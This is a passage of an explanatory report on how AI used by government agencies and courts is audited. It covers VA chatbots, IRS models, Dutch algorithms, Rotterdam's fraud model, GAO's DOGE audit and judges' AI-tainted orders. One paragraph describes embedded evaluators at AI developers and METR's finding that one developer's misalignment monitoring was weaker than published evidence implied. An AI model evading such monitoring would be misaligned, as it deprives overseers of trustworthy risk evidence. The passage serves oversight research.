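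VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used the output. The inspectors called the comparison flawed. A search engine finds pages that already exist, while a chatbot writes new text, which can include claims that appear in no source. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Under M-25-21, agencies are to remove needless bureaucracy, but they must also have safeguards in proportion to the risk. The inspectors had the better argument, because a wrong dose in a patient's notes is equally dangerous whichever program wrote it.

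The inspectors also searched VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year of errors and near misses, and found no mention of AI. If staff had mentioned AI in one report in 10,000, a year's reports would have included about 18. With so many people using the chatbots, it seems more likely that nobody had recorded their role in incidents than that they had caused none. The form had no category for AI, and patient records did not identify which notes AI had drafted. VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for an AI category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision.

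### Missing checks and unmeasured harm

The inspectors found that important checks were missing, but they did not measure harm. They did not compare chatbot notes with what happened in appointments or identify any injured patients. Their evidence about error rates came from a study of AI-written clinical notes by Elham Asgari and colleagues, who found invented content at a rate of 1.5 per cent. Of those inventions, 44 per cent might affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

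If 1.5 per cent of sentences contain an invention and 44 per cent of those are serious, about 0.66 per cent of sentences contain a serious one. A 30-sentence note would then have an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.9934³⁰) of containing at least one, assuming that errors occur independently. They probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower the share of affected notes. The study also did not test VA's chatbots or prompts, and clinicians may catch many mistakes before signing.

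The inspectors could have measured the risk more directly by running the 79 clinical prompts on staged appointments. Ten appointments per prompt would produce 790 notes, which a clinician could check in just over three working weeks at ten minutes each. The clinician would expect to find serious errors in about eight notes if the error rate were 1 per cent, and in about 79 if it were 10 per cent. Auditing a random sample of real chatbot-written notes would be better still, but VA cannot draw one until its records identify which notes a chatbot wrote.

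### What changed after the memo

The January memo had some effect within months. VA gave the patient-safety centre a place on its AI assessment subcommittee and added the centre's safety information to the support materials for new AI tools. The centre planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise and report incidents involving AI.

In June the inspectors made three recommendations: that VA define which clinical uses of the chatbots were permissible and who would oversee them, that it evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chatbots, and that it build AI into its patient-safety programmes. VA accepted the first "in principle" and the other two outright. It aimed to complete all three by April 2027, 15 months after the memo, and did not promise to suspend clinical use in the meantime.

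In its reply, VA promised performance assessments, continued monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. But the recommendation about safeguards is only to evaluate them, so VA could satisfy it by evaluating the safeguards and rejecting them. A stronger recommendation would have set a date after which clinicians could not use an untested prompt to write a patient's notes.

### The tax authority's AI

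TIGTA has repeatedly reviewed the IRS's AI. Its *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) recommended that the IRS set up its new AI governance structure faster and restrict staff access to outside AI sites. The IRS agreed to both, but TIGTA's entry on Oversight.gov, where inspectors general publish reports and track recommendations, lists them as open.

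The next review covered three AI projects for choosing which tax returns to audit. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) found that the IRS had no process for telling whether the models did better than earlier methods. Managers estimated that one model, which had taken over the initial sorting of individual returns, could lead to $26.1 million a year in extra tax assessments. But that gain came from moving 14 employees from sorting returns to auditing them, so the figure is little evidence of whether the model sorts returns well.

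TIGTA recommended a plan for measuring the models' performance. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. The following March, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, after job cuts, the IRS did not have enough skilled employees to support or develop its AI tools.

In September 2026 TIGTA published *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which covers the IRS's compliance with M-25-21. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the IRS had testing documents for only one of five AI uses. Officials told the inspectors that they had checked the quality of the data, but they had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS used AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the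 risks of some of them.

The IRS may have tested all five systems properly, but without a record, nobody else can judge the tests or repeat them after an update. The sample is also too small to describe the whole agency. Even if TIGTA had picked the five at random, the true share of uses without testing documents could be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent.

The IRS agreed with the findings and said it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data. It said it would complete impact assessments of the high-impact systems it was already using by November 2026. M-25-21 had required those assessments by 3 April.

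### Checking rules or results

Most inspector general reviews of AI compare an agency's practices with written requirements. Homeland Security's inspectors praised the department's progress on AI governance and identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The Agriculture Department's inspectors passed an AI inventory that they could not verify.

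Inspectors general have good reasons to start with compliance. The agency can't easily dispute a standard that the White House wrote, and inspectors can look for a missing impact assessment without working out the right answer in thousands of cases. They may also find the gap before anyone gets hurt. But a compliance review checks only what the rule requires. M-25-21 lets an agency set itself a low pass mark, so the agency could comply fully and still run a system that is often wrong.

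An inspection team's skills probably matter too. The qualifications listed for the VA inspection team were in psychology, social work, law and medicine. Those are suited to judging whether a poor note could harm a patient, but designing a statistical test of a language model takes different skills. An office without a statistician could borrow one from another inspector general.

TIGTA has tested results in other reviews. For *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), its staff visited walk-in tax offices unannounced. Employees failed to give complete or accurate answers in 33 per cent of the 91 visits, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*. Inspectors could ask a chatbot the same sort of questions at much lower cost.

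They did something similar for TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), which covers the chat services for people who owe tax. The automated chatbot gives preprogrammed answers. Inspectors found 29 inadequate responses and 44 keywords or questions that it could not handle properly. These findings gave the IRS a list of faults to repair, though not an error rate, and it began repairing them once the inspectors pointed them out. TIGTA had raised its concerns in June 2025, a year before the report, which still lists the related recommendation as open.

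The same audit covered live chats with IRS employees. The IRS had made this service permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked. The service's statistics showed one employee apparently handling 603 chats at once, although the software allows only three. More than half of the chats ended without resolving the taxpayer's problem, though the records were too unreliable for an exact figure. A review that checked only whether the IRS collected performance data could have missed these problems.

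### When inspectors use the tool they inspect

The VA inspectors explained in an appendix that they used Copilot Chat, one of the two chatbots under review, to go through interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses. Colleagues had evaluated the prompts, and the team checked the output against the original material. This was more care than VA took, since it had not centrally evaluated the prompts its clinicians used.

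However, an inspector who checks a summary against its source will notice an invented statement but may miss an omission unless she reads the whole source. In the study the inspectors cited, omissions (3.5 per cent) were more common than inventions (1.5 per cent). An omission could harm an investigation, because the most important evidence may be one remark in a long interview. The team could measure this risk by having someone read a random sample of transcripts without the chatbot and list the relevant passages, then counting how many the chatbot had missed.

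The inspectors also said their own use was not high-impact, because they did not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. This is reasonable if they read the evidence themselves, and the same condition applies to officials who use AI to screen résumés. The inspectors may have learned about the chatbot's faults by using it. Their use also gave them a small stake in finding it acceptable, although their criticisms suggest this did not sway them much.

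### Access and continuity

An outsider would have struggled to do most of this work. The VA team read internal messages and minutes, and heard the comparison with search engines directly from the officials who relied on it. TIGTA's access was also valuable in a dispute over tax records that the IRS had shared with immigration enforcement. Several lawsuits had challenged the sharing, but a TIGTA report gave the first official account of how much data was involved, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*.

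Inspectors general can also return to a subject year after year, while a journalist may move on once a story has run. TIGTA examined the IRS's AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and could compare what the agency had promised with what it had done. It also has the staff to examine many subjects, and issued 37 audits and 15 inspection reports in the six months to September 2025, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025).

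### Dependence on the president

The strongest reason to doubt inspectors general is that they belong to the executive branch they investigate. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an office that is part of the Treasury but operates independently. That independence is limited because the president nominates the inspectors general of the major departments, can dismiss them and proposes their budgets.

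On 24 January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. They included those at Veterans Affairs, Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, whose offices later published findings on AI. Trump did not give Congress either the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each dismissal that a 2022 amendment to the Act requires.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the officials, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule gives Congress time to object and requires a president to put his reasons in writing. But it offers an inspector general little protection if a dismissal stands even when the president breaks the rule.

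Inspectors general also face pressure through their funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that inspectors general share, and Oversight.gov went offline for a time. The president's budget request for 2027 would give TIGTA 17 per cent less than Congress approved for 2026, according to the Treasury Department. TIGTA's total staff would still rise slightly, from 713 to 739, because it would pay more of them from a fund that Congress created in 2022. That would protect its work for now but leave it more dependent on temporary money.

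Inspectors general were still publishing unwelcome findings in late 2026. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had advised its secretary, yet her office criticised how the department's leaders had introduced the chatbots. This is only mild evidence of independence, since few presidents would care much about a hospital chatbot. TIGTA's report on the tax records is stronger evidence, because it raised security concerns about an arrangement that served one of the president's main policies.

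Outsiders can't tell from published reports which investigations inspectors were too afraid to open. TIGTA publishes a list of the reviews it plans for each year, so outsiders can check which ones led to reports and ask what happened to the rest. But this wouldn't reveal subjects that inspectors were afraid to put on the list.

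## Auditing from outside: national audit offices, researchers and journalists

A *national audit office* is a state auditor independent of the government it audits, and it usually reports to the legislature. GAO works for the US Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. Researchers and journalists are freer than audit offices to choose their subjects, but they have no special right to an agency's records. The findings an outside audit can establish therefore depend largely on what the auditor gets to see.

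### What an audit examines

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint guide to auditing machine learning, and Brazil's helped with the current version. According to the UK National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, the guide covers governance, data, model development, testing before launch, control of changes and live operation. GAO published its own framework in 2021 and was still recommending it in 2026. It has 31 practices under four headings (governance, data, performance and monitoring), with questions to ask and evidence to collect for each.

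| Subject | Typical question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | Does the law allow the rule that the system applies? | Documents |
| Data | Do the training records resemble the people the system will judge? | Documents and a sample of the data |
| Model | How does a person's score change if one fact about them changes? | The model, or permission to submit test cases |
| Outcomes by group | How often does the system wrongly flag parents, compared with other people? | Case outcomes and ground truth |
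| Human use | How often do staff overrule the system, and are they right to? | Logs, interviews and case outcomes |
| Security | Who can change the model or copy its data? | Access records and technical tests |

An auditor can learn a lot from documents alone. Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* suggests two questions that require no technical knowledge: whether the agency had a clear goal, and whether anyone can maintain the model once the consultants leave. A lawyer would have needed only Robodebt's averaging rule and the benefits statute to see that the scheme was unlawful. Documents can also expose an inflated accuracy figure by showing that the developers tested the model on the same records they trained it on, in which case it will probably do worse on new cases.

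An agency's documents describe what it believes about its system, which may be wrong. In its framework, GAO therefore tells auditors to sample and analyse the training data instead of accepting the agency's own assessment. GAO also asks agencies to decide how much drift in a model's performance they will accept. This is close to a rule for when to stop using the model, although each agency chooses its own limit.

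With access to the model, an auditor can change one fact about a person, keep the rest the same and see whether the score changes. This test can miss bias. Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, did not use nationality, so changing an applicant's nationality would not have changed any score. Only the outcomes of real cases revealed the first version's bias against people with non-Western nationalities. The test can also suggest bias where there is none. If a model gives parents higher scores, that may be unfair, or parents' claims may really contain more errors. The auditor needs correct answers for a sample of cases to tell which.

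Auditing AI takes a team with mixed skills. Daniel Lambauer wrote in the National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that auditors need to know common programming languages and understand cloud services. He also described a typical failure that a programmer alone might miss, in which developers focus on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance and fairness.

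The agency also has to prepare for audits. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the features of a system that make an independent assessment possible, such as logs and traceable data. They report that developers often regard this documentation as optional and time-consuming. Auditors can't later reconstruct logs that nobody kept, so the agency has to keep them from the day the system launches.

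Readers of an audit should check which rows of the table it covered. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that laws use "audit" both for an organisation's self-assessment and for a rigorous independent review with access to the data.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office rather than a court, was among the first to examine a group of government algorithms against a single standard. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) consulted many public bodies and wrote one. The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

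The auditors then applied these requirements to nine algorithms in use. They chose systems with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included different kinds of algorithm from different areas of government. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) gives the results.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
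|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Helps decide whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
| Tax office's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
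| Enterprise agency | Helps decide which businesses get Covid support | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts; no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreigners have already registered | Failed on several counts; no agreement with its contractor on who was responsible for what |
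| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts; same problem with its contractor, and could not verify that the algorithm worked |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Anyone with access might be able to corrupt the data behind thousands of decisions.

The passport case shows why it helps that an audit office does not have to wait for complaints. Someone whose photograph the software rejects will probably take another one rather than complain. If the software rejected people with darker skin more often, no single applicant could discover this, and the agency responsible could not have discovered it either.

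The auditors chose these algorithms partly because they were risky, so the six failures out of nine are weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general. A pass means that an organisation has its algorithm under control, but not that the algorithm rarely misjudges a driver's fitness. To find out how often it does, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of drivers.

In response to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the responsible minister promised immediate action. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the auditors called their reaction "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. The auditors also warned against simply switching algorithms off. They reported that the Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal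 care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### From nine algorithms to whole governments

The Netherlands Court of Audit later surveyed 70 organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), asking which AI systems they used or had used. All 70 replied and listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were still experimental. For more than half the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5 per cent, or about 22 systems, appeared in the public Algorithm Register.

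The organisations reported these figures themselves, so they are probably too favourable, since an official has little reason to say a risk assessment is missing when it isn't. The auditors also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. American agencies have the same incentive under M-25-21.

The Dutch audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, returned to the police in May 2026, when it included a police algorithm named iTrechter in its yearly audit of the justice ministry. Audit offices, like inspectors general, have the advantage of making repeated visits.

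Other countries' auditors have mostly asked whether governments are ready for AI. In March 2026, 12 audit offices, including those of Albania and Switzerland, published a joint review of their governments' preparations. Israel's audit office coordinated the review (SAI Israel, 2026). The National Audit Office of Lithuania, one of the 12, summarises its own findings in *Performance Audit Reports*. It found that the public sector had no guidelines or requirements for assessing the risks of AI, and that public bodies did not identify those risks, carry out impact assessments or have plans to reduce the risks. Lithuania had also set aside €42.35 million for language resources that AI developers need, but the projects were late, and public bodies would not get the results until 2026.

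Like most inspector general reviews, these readiness reviews can't show whether any particular system treats people correctly. The Canadian auditors who questioned a tax chatbot showed that testing a system's results directly doesn't have to be expensive.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists have examined one model more thoroughly than most audit offices have examined any. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built by the consultancy Accenture to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and a high score could lead to an investigation. Wired magazine, working with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reported that the model used 315 facts about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' personal impressions.

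In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes how the reporters obtained Rotterdam's model. They sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe, asking for the code, training data and evaluations of similar models. Only Rotterdam provided the model file, after a year of negotiation. The city released the training data by accident, in the source code of charts that officials sent the reporters. Getting everything they needed took almost two years.

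The model file let the reporters calculate scores themselves. They varied a characteristic such as parenthood and measured how much the score changed. Scores rose for women, for parents and for people who spoke little Dutch, and the reporters concluded that the model discriminated by gender and ethnicity. It could discriminate by ethnicity without the city entering anyone's ethnicity, because language skills partly reveal it.

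Such effects matter most in combination. In an invented example, the city investigates everyone who scores above 0.60, and a man with no children who speaks fluent Dutch scores 0.50. If being a woman, having a child and speaking poor Dutch each add 0.04, none of them alone would lead to an investigation, but a mother who speaks poor Dutch would score 0.62 and be investigated. An audit that tested one characteristic at a time and looked only at who scored above 0.60 would miss the combined effect.

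The experiment showed what drove the scores. Measuring how often the model was wrong about people in each group would have required reliable results for a random sample of recipients, which the experiment could not provide.

The findings also came too late to end the model's use. Rotterdam's local audit office had criticised it in 2021 for possible bias, and the city stopped using it that year, two years before the reporters published. Their work did explain the failure to the people it had affected.

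The city had the model and the data, so it could have run the same tests at any time. But it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's benefits agency, CNAF, also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, so neither agency could have told a claimant whether its model was fair. Amsterdam, by contrast, ran the reporters' tests on its own data and gave them the totals. This kept individual records private, but the reporters had to trust Amsterdam's figures.

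Rotterdam got the bad publicity partly because it was more open than cities that refused the same request. Officials elsewhere could reasonably conclude that refusing is safer when disclosure is voluntary. A legal duty to disclose would remove the advantage of refusing because it would apply to every city.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to misreport what she sees. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of an alternative, run with the state's regulator.

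They took 473 factories and randomly selected 233 for new rules, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did, so the auditors had reported at most about one violator in eight. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

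This is strong evidence that letting organisations choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits. It applies to AI most directly where a company or agency looks for a favourable reviewer. Since July 2023, for instance, New York City has barred employers from screening staff with AI unless they obtain a bias audit, but employers can choose and pay the auditor. The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and where it requires an outside assessor, the provider usually picks and pays it.

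Duflo and colleagues' numbers don't apply to AI audits. They could tell who had lied because a technician can return to a chimney and measure its emissions again. AI auditors often have no agreed standard, so two honest teams could reach different verdicts on the same model. A second team could still repeat part of the work, for example by deciding a fifth of the sampled cases without seeing the first team's answers.

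The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeated measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get weaker results. Gujarat also had enough auditors to draw from, whereas only a few firms may be able to audit a large language model, and some of them will want other work from the vendor whose model they audit.

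Finally, the regulator could punish factories for serious pollution. A truthful audit of a public agency might change nothing if nobody can penalize the agency.

National audit offices avoid the main problem because the agency under audit neither chooses nor pays them. An agency that hires a private auditor could get some of the same protection by asking the audit office to select the firm, set the fee and receive the report first.

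### When agencies refuse to answer

An auditor's independence doesn't guarantee access to the records it needs. In March 2025, GAO began examining what teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January, could do with the computer systems of six agencies. The audit covered data practices rather than AI, but GAO needed the kind of records an auditor would want for an AI system, such as records of who could open it, who could change its data and what training those people had.

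GAO's *DOGE* (2026), which came out 18 months later, shows how little it got.

| Agency | Which systems the team could use | Whether the team followed security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial answer | Limited documents |
| Department of Education | Partial answer | Limited documents |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial answer | Limited documents |
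| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial answer | No answer |
| Small Business Administration | No answer | No answer |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No answer | No answer |

The four agencies that answered the question about access reported more than 23 systems in total, some containing sensitive personal information. GAO could not determine whether team members could view or alter that information. The Department of Education supplied security rules signed by five of its six team members, then ignored repeated requests for the sixth signature, according to GAO.

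Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, reports that three agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding records from GAO. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also complained of an "undue burden". The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. GAO replied that it had a clear legal right to the records, that it had routinely obtained similar ones from these and other agencies, and that it kept them as confidential as the agencies had to.

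The bureau's objection about burden seems weak, because what it failed to supply included proof that the remaining members of one team had completed their security training. The argument about minority members is more troubling. When one party controls both Congress and the White House, the minority has the strongest motive to request an audit, so letting only the majority request them would prevent many audits of a sitting administration.

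Two related reviews show what the missing records might have revealed. In April 2026, GAO reported that a DOGE team had broad access to three Treasury payment systems, that the Treasury had not fully applied its controls, and that a team member had failed to secure information properly. The same month, it reported no evidence that the DOGE team at the National Labor Relations Board had opened any of the personnel systems it had asked to use. The auditors had enough access to expose failures at the Treasury and largely clear the labor board, but not to do either for Veterans Affairs or the Small Business Administration.

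*Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an August report in which GAO could not verify that all DOGE employees had completed mandatory steps to avoid conflicts of interest, again because agencies withheld information. GAO can go to court for records, but when it sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for details of his energy task force, a judge dismissed the case because GAO's head lacked standing to bring it.

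An agency shouldn't benefit from refusing an auditor's request, though a refusal doesn't prove wrongdoing. An audit office can publish a list of what it asked for and did not receive, as GAO in effect did, and legislators can treat any controls the agency didn't document as absent until it shows otherwise.

### Trade secrets

Sometimes an agency responds to outside questions but withholds information it says belongs to its vendor. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, asked public bodies about Fraudcaster, a system that predicts benefits fraud. Its maker, Pondera, has been owned by Thomson Reuters since 2020. Feathers reports that many agencies never replied. Some sent their contracts, which required Pondera to deliver tests of the system's validity. When the group asked for the test results, agencies resisted, and some called the results proprietary or confidential.

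In 2021, more than 30 Michigan legislators sponsored a bill to require an independent expert to be hired to audit the code of MiDAS, the system behind the state's false fraud findings. The bill never got out of committee.

Vendors and agencies have legitimate reasons not to publish a system's code. A vendor doesn't want competitors to copy a model it spent years building, and a benefits office doesn't want claimants to learn which answers avoid an investigation. These reasons don't justify hiding the code from an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality. They also barely apply to error rates, because knowing that a system wrongly flags 8 per cent of claimants doesn't help anyone to copy or evade it.

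Secrecy can also keep the agency itself from understanding the system it uses, as it may have done with the Dutch passport software. The agency can prevent this most easily before it signs the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale. It could insist on the right to test the system, the same right for any public auditor, and permission to publish the results. It should also require the vendor to keep old versions, because an auditor can't use the current model to examine decisions made with an earlier one.

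### Assessors inside AI companies

An agency that buys a language model depends on a developer whose training methods and internal tests it can't see. In late 2026, two leading developers gave outsiders internal access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

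In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

An early result suggests that access to unpublished evidence makes a difference. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed the claim in October and thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

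These assessors are less independent than bank examiners, however. A bank can't choose its examiner, negotiate the scope of the examination or end it, whereas these developers invited their assessors and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. That gives an assessor who wants to stay a reason to soften criticism. Gujarat's factories had similar power over their auditors. METR's criticism shows that an invited assessor can still be frank, but a stronger system would have someone other than the developer appoint the assessors and rotate them before they become too friendly with the staff.

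These assessors also study the developers' models and safeguards, not what a benefits office does with them. But a large agency could borrow the idea and give desks, logins and permission to read the system's logs to a few auditors from the national audit office. The auditors would see problems as staff encountered them, instead of asking for records 18 months later.

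## Checking AI used by courts

Judges have to be free to decide against the government, so democracies generally keep officials and legislators out of individual decisions. An audit office therefore can't ask a judge to justify a ruling the way it can ask a benefits agency to justify a refusal. American courts are also exempt from many of the rules that open an agency's AI to scrutiny. M-25-21 treats AI that informs bail decisions as high-impact, but it binds executive agencies, not courts. The Freedom of Information Act, which outsiders use to get agencies' records, doesn't cover the federal judiciary either. A bill announced in Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Schiff, Johnson, and Goldman Introduce Judicial Reform Package to Increase Transparency* (2026) would extend it to judges.

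The right answer is often harder to establish in court than in a tax office. When judges disagree about whether a contract was ambiguous or a witness was honest, the legal system settles the matter by letting one court make the final decision. Courts therefore rely mainly on appeals to correct their mistakes.

### What appeals miss

Appeals have several strengths as a check on AI. The losing side has a motive to read the ruling closely, and judges who had no part in it can overturn it. If a ruling cites a case that doesn't exist, a lawyer can find that out in minutes.

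But many people accept a bad ruling because an appeal would cost more than the case is worth, and a bail order may expire before a higher court can hear a challenge. Those who do appeal may not have a lawyer to check the citations. In the federal appeals court for the western states, people without lawyers filed 49 per cent of appeals last year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

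Higher courts also defer to findings of fact. A US federal appeals court overturns a trial judge's finding only if it is clearly wrong, partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses. Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot to summarise 900 pages of testimony, and the summary leaves out a nurse's statement that a patient complained of pain. The judge relies on the summary and finds that the patient never complained. If the patient appeals, the higher court may defer to that finding because it assumes the judge heard the nurse and didn't believe her, when nobody decided whether to believe her.

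Errors in an AI-generated transcript could be even harder to correct, because appeal judges work from the transcript. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts* describes a bill that would create a 15-member group, including 11 outside experts, to evaluate AI speech tools in the federal courts.

The parties often don't know that a court used AI. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, about 62 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their work, mostly for legal research, and 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. Because so few replied, the true share of the sample who had used AI could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the other 390 judges had, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Judges may also not know whether their staff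 use AI, as one judge discovered in the summer of 2025.

### The withdrawn orders of 2025

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, declined to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025) lists them: statements that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and wrong outcomes for earlier cases. The lawyers did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion and in late August issued a corrected one that reached the same result.

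MeriTalk reported that on 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. The defendants asked him to clarify the order, and he replaced it three days later.

Neals wrote in his corrected opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft". Wingate at first called his mistakes "clerical". In October, both judges described the role of AI after Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about it. Neals (2025) said that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research, although Neals had told staff orally that they could not. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said that their chambers had released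 an early draft without the usual reviews.

Neals has since put his ban in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites. These changes should help, but an extra review is no use if staff can still publish a draft that nobody has reviewed. The court's filing system could prevent this by rejecting any order that lacks the judge's recorded approval.

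Opposing lawyers caught the errors in both cases, without an appeal. They represented a listed company and defendants who included a state's attorney general. A tenant without a lawyer would have been much less likely to look up the quotations. Invented quotations are also among the easiest AI errors to prove, whereas a summary that underweights one side's evidence may contain no false statement.

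Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would rely on them. That concern was reasonable, but a court could address it by marking an order "withdrawn" and leaving it up, which would let outsiders study what went wrong. Wingate noted that no policy required him to mark a corrected opinion as substantively changed.

### What the guidance asks of judges

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it for Grassley:

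- Users should not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
- They should independently verify everything it produces, and take extreme care with novel legal questions.
- They should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.
- They remain accountable for the work.
- Courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

The office described these points as "suggestions", so the guidance requires very little. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the courts also declined to release the text, so it is hard for a litigant to argue that a judge departed from it. By contrast, the judiciary of England and Wales has published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that covers how its judges use AI and what safeguards apply.

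In Jaitley and colleagues' survey, run four months after the guidance went out, 24 per cent of judges had no official policy on AI in their chambers and 46 per cent said court administrators had not offered them training. By September 2026 the judiciary's 24-member AI task force had made 30 recommendations and expected to produce more guidance within a year, according to InternetUA. Officials are close to shelving a separate, stalled effort to write court rules for AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The main proposal concerned machine-generated evidence that parties submit, so it would not have governed judges' own use of AI.

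### Whether courts should have an inspector general

The US federal judiciary has no inspector general. *H.R. 1811*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2025, would create one, but PolicySoup's *H.R. 1811 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

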